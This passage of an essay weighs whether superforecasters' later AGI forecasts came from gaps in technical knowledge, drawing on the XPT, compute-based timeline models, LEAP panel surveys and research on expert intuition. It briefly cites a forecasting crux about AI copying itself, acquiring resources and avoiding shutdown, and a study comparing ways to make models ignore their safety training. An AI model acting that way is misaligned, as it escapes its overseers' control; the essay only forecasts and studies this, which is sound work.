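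Superforecasters usually know more about forecasting than AI researchers do, so knowledge of the task may have helped here too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also points out that, in their written reasons, superforecasters were among those who most clearly argued that the benchmark's design made an early AI win likely. Many of its questions involved weather, sport or financial data, on which AI systems have an advantage. New systems also entered every two weeks, so one might pass the human score by chance.

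Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, noted that superforecasters were still well ahead on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about unusual events. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI had scored slightly better than the superforecasters' median on those questions too, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

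## How much of the AGI gap comes from technical beliefs

The fourth premise of the charge is that the superforecasters' later AGI dates deserve less weight because of their technical mistakes. This is fair only if the mistakes made the dates late. The XPT did not require forecasters to forecast again with corrected figures, but Hadshar ran the superforecasters' technical forecasts through two models that turn such figures into dates. In later studies, forecasters predicted what would follow if AI reached a given ability.

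### From compute to a date

Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", forecasts transformative AI by estimating when somebody could afford enough compute to build it. Nobody knew how much would be enough with 2020 methods, so she used estimates from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or the computation all animals' brains performed over evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the evolutionary figure is about 10⁴⁵ operations, compared with 10²³ for training GPT-3. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept the other 10% for the possibility that they are all far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. This gave her a probability that any given amount of compute would be enough. She then forecast spending, prices and algorithmic progress to estimate how much effective compute a developer could afford each year.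 If the amount affordable in 2050 has a 46% chance of being enough, the model gives a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

The result is the chance that developers can afford the compute. It doesn't allow for other delays, such as a government ban.

### Changing only the inputs

Hadshar replaced Cotra's forecasts of spending, prices and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters' and kept the rest of the model unchanged. For the "fast" and "slow" rows, she used more extreme values. The typical superforecaster gave only a 5% chance that the true figure would lie beyond each one.

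| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters', median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters', fast | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters', slow | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The superforecasters' median inputs cut the probability for 2050 by more than half and push the median date back by about forty years. Most of the change comes from slower growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of computing. Cotra reasoned that by 2040 a large company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a transformative project and spend $100 billion of it on compute for the final training run. With the superforecasters' inputs, the largest run in 2040 would cost about $130 million.

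When Hadshar used the XPT experts' median inputs instead, the model gave results similar to those from the superforecasters' inputs. In this model, differences over compute explain little of why the experts expected AGI sooner. The exception was the experts' fast inputs, which gave a 51% chance by 2050. The comparison covers all the XPT's experts, not only the AI specialists.

The second model, which Epoch AI released in May 2023, estimates the compute needed from scaling laws instead of biology. Epoch AI's default inputs extend historical trends and don't represent its staff's overall opinion. Hadshar averaged five runs of the model for each set of inputs, since its results vary slightly from run to run:

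| | Epoch AI's inputs | XPT experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Here the experts' inputs give earlier dates than the superforecasters', by 13 years at the median. Both groups' inputs give much later dates than Epoch AI's.

Accurate inputs would have made an even larger difference than Cotra's, because she too had underestimated algorithmic progress. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of her model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research and gave a median date of 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements and newer projections into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030.

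### What the superforecasters answered directly

With the superforecasters' own inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and Epoch AI's gives 53%. But in the questionnaire after the tournament, the median superforecaster put only 3.75% on transformative AI by 2070 and 13% on AGI. So their technical forecasts were not the only reason their probabilities were so low.

By a rough estimate from Epoch AI's model, technical inputs account for about a third of the gap between the model's default forecast and the superforecasters' own forecasts. Replacing the default inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the model's probability for 2070 from 76% to 53%, a drop of 23 percentage points. The result is still 40 points above the 13% that superforecasters gave for AGI and 49 points above the 3.75% they gave for transformative AI.

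The experts' inputs to the model gave 65% by 2070, but when Hadshar's colleagues asked them directly, their median was 16%. That is 49 points lower, the same gap as for the superforecasters, so whatever made people discount the model affected both groups.

The superforecasters and AI experts were much closer to each other than either group was to the models, so better inputs might have closed most of the gap between the two groups. In Epoch AI's model, switching from the superforecasters' inputs to the defaults multiplies the odds of transformative AI by 2070 (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by about 2.8. If the odds in the superforecasters' own forecasts had risen by the same factor, their 13% for AGI would have become about 30%, and their 3.75% for transformative AI about 10%. The AI experts who answered the same questionnaire gave 20% and 15%.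 This calculation favors the charge, because it assumes that the superforecasters' dates depended on compute as strongly as the model's do. Based on the superforecasters' comments, Hadshar thinks it unlikely that they would have accepted Cotra's assumptions.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this kind of forecast back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 predicted AGI by 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. A superforecaster who knew this history could reasonably have put little weight on another such forecast. But around 2000, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used a similar method to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which looks much better today.

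The part of the gap that the inputs don't explain may still be technical. The XPT had no question about how much compute transformative AI would need, and Cotra's model is very sensitive to that estimate. If the requirement is low enough, transformative AI could arrive very soon even with the slow growth in spending that superforecasters expected. Someone who doubted that any amount of compute would be enough without new ideas would give a low probability however fast spending grew. That doubt is a belief about machine learning, and putting different spending forecasts into the model can't test it.

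Definitions cause more trouble, because Cotra meant software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, while the questionnaire asked about a single year of growth above 15%. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of her model for lay readers, sets no growth threshold and focuses on AI that can automate the work behind scientific and technological progress.

Technical inputs appear to explain the entire gap on another question, which asked whether Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. During the tournament, the superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance and the experts gave it 45.5%. Cotra's model gives 20% by that year with the superforecasters' inputs and 46% with Cotra's. The match is probably a coincidence, since the experts' own median inputs give a figure much closer to 20% than to 46%, and AI could convince Bostrom without transforming the economy.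 But it shows that how much of the gap technical inputs explain depends heavily on which AGI forecast one uses.

The superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers to two similar questions. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference. The experts were even less consistent, with 36% and 61% on the same two questions. Because the answers varied this much, "about a third" is only a rough estimate.

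### Sceptics and worried participants on AI risk

The institute ran a follow-up study with 22 participants to find out what else divided the two sides. The study was about the risk from AI rather than when AGI would arrive, so it can explain the AGI gap only indirectly. Its main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

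The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, had each put less than 1% on extinction from AI in the XPT. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, including the Cold Takes summary of Cotra's model, so they had at least seen the argument that growing compute could bring transformative AI within decades.

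Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the best 33.

The sceptics' median hardly moved, ending at 0.12%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but discussion may have caused little of that fall. Six of the group's members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

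Rosenberg and colleagues found that expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. On some technical questions, the sceptics expected at least as much progress by 2030 as the worried group. Their median was 70% on a question about AI coding, where the worried group's was 65%, and 20% on one about AI solving new mathematical problems, where the worried group's was 10%. The sceptics expected less progress on other questions, including one about robotics, where they gave 5% and the worried group gave 20%.

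The sceptics would have changed their risk forecasts very little if they had been wrong about these abilities. One question was whether AI would write and deploy software better at writing AI without being asked to. If that happened by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.21%, about twice the original figure but still a hundredth of the worried group's.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce their disagreement by only about 5% on average. Most of that reduction would come from worried participants lowering their estimates of the risk if no group reached that conclusion. If one did, the median sceptic would raise their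 estimate to 1%.

The two groups differed more about what would happen after AI became very capable than about whether it would. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics put the chance of a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 at 2%, and the worried group put it at 43%. The highest sceptic forecast on the growth question was 11.2%, below the worried group's lowest forecast of 15%.

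Sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought people would still be needed for many important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because of its cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% from the worried group. An economist or an engineer may be able to judge these points as well as a machine learning researcher. Other reasons were more technical. Some expected AI to run short of useful training data, and one thought "new conceptual breakthroughs" would be necessary to get beyond pattern matching.

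Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the disagreement came from different long-run expectations and from worldviews that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. If three out of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the typical worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the typical sceptic's would stay the same.

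These answers about hypothetical events are unstable. Participants considered two versions of a question about AI causing two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030. The worried group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after about ten minutes' thought on one version. After about an hour on the other, it was 17%, lower than the 25% they had started with. The date of 2450 is also hard to interpret. Responding to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers who served their interests.

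Direct evidence may bring forecasters together more than arguments do. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after respondents saw one another's forecasts and the results of the laboratory study where novices attempted virus-related tasks. Since respondents saw both, it isn't clear which had the greater effect.

### If AI could do a month of research

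In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast what would happen if AI reached certain abilities by 2027. The experts all had experience forecasting AI trends, and five also had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine learning research. They were therefore not typical of AI researchers, many of whom have never made a formal forecast.

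One question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least as large a factor as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%.

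The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecast. They seem to have given a lower figure at first mainly because they doubted that AI would be able to do such research in time. Whether it will is a technical question, so this result supports the charge. Convincing the superforecasters that this ability was coming would have removed most of the disagreement.

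Other assumptions did less to narrow the gap. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the survey's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Assuming that AI would outperform people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, barely changed either group's forecasts because many participants already expected this by 2027.

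The survey also asked about four extreme effects on society, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, while the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap remained. For instance, doubling both forecasts would raise 0.4% to 0.8% and 20% to 40%.

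In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether the acceleration meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. METR warns that participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so with groups this small, replacing one or two people could have changed the medians substantially.

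The answers to the questions about AGI and acceleration depend mostly on what AI can do. The answers to those about energy and transformative AI, which is measured by a year of 15% economic growth, also depend on how quickly factories, power grids and governments respond. Better technical knowledge would therefore probably have led the superforecasters to forecast AGI sooner, but changed their forecasts of transformative AI less.

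## Did superforecasters move their AGI dates as evidence came in?

If superforecasters in 2022 expected AGI late only because they lacked information, their dates should have moved towards the experts' as the next few years of public progress supplied it. By the spring of 2026, the gap between the two groups had disappeared, according to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey.

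### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, whom the institute found through Good Judgment, and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers mostly chose experts from lists of highly cited authors, contributors to large models and staff of policy institutes. More than half of the computer scientists are professors.

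Only 20 of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the leading labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The institute corrects for both imbalances by weighting the answers, which changes the results very little.

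Experts receive $2,000 a year for taking part and superforecasters $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy and for good rationales. The superforecasters still put in more work. They spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 for the experts, and 47% of their rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

In those 2025 surveys, superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%, and the other differences were not statistically significant. Superforecasters expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts expected 20%. But superforecasters were more optimistic about drug discovery, expecting drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

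### AGI dates in spring 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote in the institute's summary gives a different standard, under which AI has to beat the best humans at most such tasks.)

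Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median probability was 80% for both superforecasters and experts. The median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, who put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

These years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the dates by which panellists think AGI more likely than not. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical superforecaster gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, and the typical expert gave it the same chance by 2050. The experts' overall probability passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

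In the XPT, superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, and experts gave it 45.5%. Over the next four years, the superforecasters' probability roughly doubled, while the experts' stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The comparison is rough because the 2022 question was about Bostrom's opinion instead of a panel's, and at most 15 experts answered it. The XPT's experts also leaned towards effective altruism, while LEAP's include many economists and policy researchers who may never have expected AGI soon. This change in the experts could explain why their figure didn't rise, but it can't explain why the superforecasters' figure doubled.

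LEAP's next two surveys covered other subjects. The ninth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes, cybercrime and political risks. The tenth, which closed on July 7, covered AI's possible effects on health and wealth. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly, and saw only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Like the XPT's superforecasters, these experts would therefore consider a year of 15% growth unlikely even after very capable AI had arrived.

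### How far the same people moved

LEAP hadn't asked for AGI dates before, so there is no direct record of how individual panellists changed theirs. But the institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 from its first survey, nine months earlier. The question used the writer Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity one of the century (level 8) and agriculture one of the millennium (level 9). Level 10 is for events comparable to the rise of humans.

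The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which closed roughly half the gap between them. In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters thought the most likely outcome was a technology of the decade. By 2026, the largest group thought it was a technology of the century.

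About three quarters of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The scale is subjective, so nobody can ever score the answers. Still, they are better evidence of learning than the AGI dates, because the same people answered the same question twice.

### Forecasts that AI soon overtook

The panel saw a lot of new evidence in those nine months. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030, and fewer than a quarter expected 90% or more. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026.

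In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the top AI score on a test of difficult programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The test was small, and GPT-5.2 reached that score by solving five problems. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

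In the spring 2026 survey, panellists still forecast slower progress than the latest trend implied. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and both groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were about 3.5 hours. That is 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. This matches the pace in METR's older data, but the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

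METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours can't settle the question, because it is the time horizon at a 50% success rate and is based on a different set of tasks. A model's 80% horizon is shorter, sometimes several times shorter. Todd forecast an 80% horizon of six hours for the end of 2026 and thought in late October that this was on track.

Panellists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If the horizon is around six hours at the end of 2026, it should pass eight hours in early 2027, even if it goes back to doubling every seven months. All three medians would then be too late, with the superforecasters' the closest.

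The experts' two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Going from about 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean that horizons double only about once every three years. The superforecasters' medians imply a much milder slowdown, with a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Experts might have a technical reason to expect such a sharp slowdown. Or many of them may have picked a plausible year without counting the doublings, which is the mistake that critics attribute to superforecasters.

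People who forecast well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. If they expect to raise a forecast next year, they already have a reason to raise it now. The panel's superforecasters and experts have both repeatedly made forecasts of AI abilities that were too low and then raised them, which suggests that both groups are still learning too slowly.

### The Millennium Prize problems

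In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems. Only one had been solved when LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked, in August and September 2025, whether AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

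According to Todd, OpenAI's AI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Both came within about 14 months of the survey, in which the typical panellist gave AI a 10% chance of solving or helping to solve at least one of the problems by the end of 2027.

The low forecasts seem to be based on the outside view. Many of those who made them cited the past rate of one solution in 25 years, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of a new solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the experts' medians. The experts forecast as if AI would play a part in every solution but not make solutions come any faster.

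Some also had a procedural reason. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and the LEAP question requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that somebody has found a solution. The 2027 question could therefore still resolve as "no", and people who doubted AI's mathematical ability would then score well.

Machine learning specialists had expected even less. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts had a 50% date of about 2038, assuming their probability rose steadily between 2030 and 2040. Progress during the eight months between the surveys may explain part of the difference. But the researchers' date makes it hard to blame the superforecasters' error on ignorance of machine learning.

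### The technical arguments panellists used

LEAP's published analysis sorts the rationales by whether the forecast was high or low, not by who wrote them, so it can't show whether superforecasters reasoned less well about technical matters than experts did. It does show that people argued from technical knowledge for both high and low forecasts.

Panellists who expected fast progress in mathematics pointed out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were still new and would improve if developers let them use more computation. They also noted that computers can check proofs, which makes it easier to train AI to produce correct ones. On AI progress in general, some extrapolated METR's time horizons and predicted systems that could do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Others expected AI to speed up its own development.

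The arguments for slow progress were just as technical. One panellist reasoned that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, needs problems whose answers somebody can score, so it might work up to the level of human experts but not beyond. Others thought that language models could only recombine patterns from their training data and that a Millennium problem would require a new kind of system. A mathematician who claimed expertise in the subject wrote that current AI seemed incapable of "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

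These arguments led to forecasts that were much too low, although some of the people making them knew the subject well. People who know how AI systems work also know which problems remain unsolved, and this can make them expect slower progress. Panellists with high forecasts often relied on a remark that took no technical knowledge to understand. In January 2025 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had let slip that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Sceptics dismissed this as corporate publicity. A different company solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, twenty months after his remark.

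Many doubts about AI's effect on society had little to do with machine learning. Panellists mentioned energy shortages and slow regulators, and said that any remaining bottleneck becomes more costly as everything around it speeds up. One compared this to a blocked Suez Canal, which costs far more during a shipping boom. Economists may be better placed than computer scientists to judge these points.

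### Predicting what the panel will say

For LEAP's AGI question, panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may differ from when it will exist. An earlier question of this kind caused a dispute. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then forecast what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average expert forecast 23% for rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

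titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two can differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. The share of the panel the expert should expect to choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%. So an expert who answers the question correctly will give 36%, and a reader will wrongly conclude that this is the expert's probability of rapid progress.

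Some panellists probably gave their own probability instead. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, whose three scenarios took up more than three pages. We therefore can't tell what the 23% measures. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its paper and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the results.

The institute chose this design because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger also argued that the method filters out stubbornness, since someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict what others will say. titotal replied that a single answer can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel, and suggested asking about both.

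Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" one has household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers by the end of 2030, which Bouchard thought extremely unlikely. Someone who reads this as the pessimistic case may come to see faster progress as normal.

The AGI question is about a majority of the panel rather than a percentage, so it is easier to understand, but it still depends on the panel's judgement. If panellists expect their colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI, their forecasts will be later than when they expect AGI to exist. This should affect superforecasters and experts in much the same way, so it matters more for the dates themselves than for the comparison between the two groups.

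After the fifth LEAP survey, Good Judgment objected to a post by the institute that called superforecasters "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability and left out the qualifications in the full report.

### Lab leaders' dates

The heads of the leading AI companies expect AGI much sooner than either group. Murphy and colleagues collected their statements from 2024 and 2025. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away.

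Hassabis has since moved closer to the others. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that he expected AGI within two to three years, or by late 2029. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

The AGI dates given by superforecasters and experts are now three years apart, and both are about twenty years later than the lab leaders' dates. If the panel's dates are too late because its members know too little about AI, that criticism now applies to computer science professors as much as to superforecasters.

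Industry staff don't necessarily share their leaders' expectations. In the 2025 surveys, Murphy and colleagues found little difference between industry staff and LEAP's other experts. Only 32 of their 408 comparisons between kinds of expert were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. But the panel has too few people from the leading labs to show what insiders as a group believe, and the comparisons predate the AGI question.

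Some of the lab leaders' dates may be early because they use a lower standard, such as "minimal AGI", which is easier to reach than outperforming the top tenth of professionals in every desk job. But Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition, so his date differs from the panel's because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

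## When to trust the intuition of machine learning researchers

Somebody who has spent years training models may have an intuition about where AI is heading that charts and written arguments don't convey. If that intuition is reliable, outsiders should give weight to researchers' predicted dates for AGI even when the stated reasons seem weak. Psychologists have studied when experienced people's intuitions can be trusted, mostly in other professions.

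### Regularity, practice and feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of earlier cases, and the expert remembers the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough that the cues people notice predict outcomes, and if people have had long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn which cues matter.

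Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. An environment can be regular even if its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but people can learn to play well because good play wins more often than bad play.

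Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. Shanteau also found that experts do better when the things they judge stay the same, which suggests that intuition is less reliable in a field that changes as fast as AI.

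Another psychologist, Robin Hogarth, distinguished "kind" from "wicked" learning environments. The blog post *Kind and Wicked* (2024) defines a kind environment as one with clear rules and immediate, accurate feedback, and a wicked one as the opposite. Kahneman and Klein use "wicked" more narrowly, for environments where feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example was an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

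### Why confidence is no guide

An expert who lacks skill at a task usually can't tell. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence depends on how well the available information fits together, and even flimsy evidence can fit well. Kahneman experienced this when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt sure about each new candidate.

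*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found the same thing among experts who predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a web page to different visitors. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. A majority vote of 15 experts got 24 of 50 tests right. More than 200 practitioners in an earlier survey could win a prize by correctly predicting six of eight real tests. Nobody did, and the average was 2.3. The probable reason is that the look of a page is a poor guide to how visitors will respond, however much practice someone has. Lack of feedback is an unlikely explanation, because people in this line of work see the results of many tests.

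### Experiments, benchmarks and AGI dates

An outsider might ask a machine learning researcher which of two experiments will work, how well the best model will score on a benchmark next year, or when AGI will arrive. These tasks offer very different opportunities to learn:

| Task | How regular is the environment? | Trials in a career | Time until feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which experiment will work | Partly regular, depending on the problem | Thousands of small experiments, few very large ones | Hours or days for small experiments, months for large ones |
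| Predict next year's benchmark scores | Often a steady trend, with sudden breaks | About 30 yearly rounds | A year |
| Date AGI | Unknown, with no past cases | None completed | Decades, unless AGI arrives sooner |

A researcher who finishes one small experiment each working day sees about 250 results a year. That is plenty of practice, but the feedback is sometimes misleading. A change can improve a score by luck, and researchers who test it only once may wrongly conclude that a useless idea works. They also learn from papers, which report successes more often than failures. Experience with small models may not carry over to the largest training runs, which take months and which most researchers never see.

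Researchers who forecast benchmark scores a year ahead get clear feedback, but only once a year. Forecasting five benchmarks at a time doesn't give them five times the practice, because a single surprise about language models can affect all five scores. Developers also replace a benchmark once models have nearly solved it, so a researcher's experience with the old one may lose its value.

AGI has not yet arrived, so researchers have had no past cases to practise on. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where AI researchers gave the earliest date at which they thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Twenty years later, only those whose date has already passed could have learned anything from the outcome, namely that their date was too early. Nobody can learn that their date was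 too late until AGI arrives. This environment could teach researchers to push their dates back whether or not AGI is near, which would make it wicked in the narrow sense. Progress towards AGI provides some feedback in the other direction, since models have recently passed many tests sooner than researchers expected.

Researchers who get good feedback on their experiments may feel as sure about AGI as they do about those experiments. Kahneman and Klein describe this problem among finance professionals and intelligence analysts, whose short-term successes make them overconfident about long-term questions. Because the confidence comes from a real skill, it is harder for the experts and everyone else to see where that skill ends.

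### How well researchers predict experiments

Machine learning experiments have regularities that a good judge could learn. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, and then asked five models to predict each result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the actual changes. The share was 94% for classifying toxic comments but only 39% for identifying dog breeds. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show whether researchers can predict these results.

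The most direct test of researchers' intuition is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The study took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks. Five researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with text, judged each of five topics, making 25 in all. About two thirds had published on their topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement.

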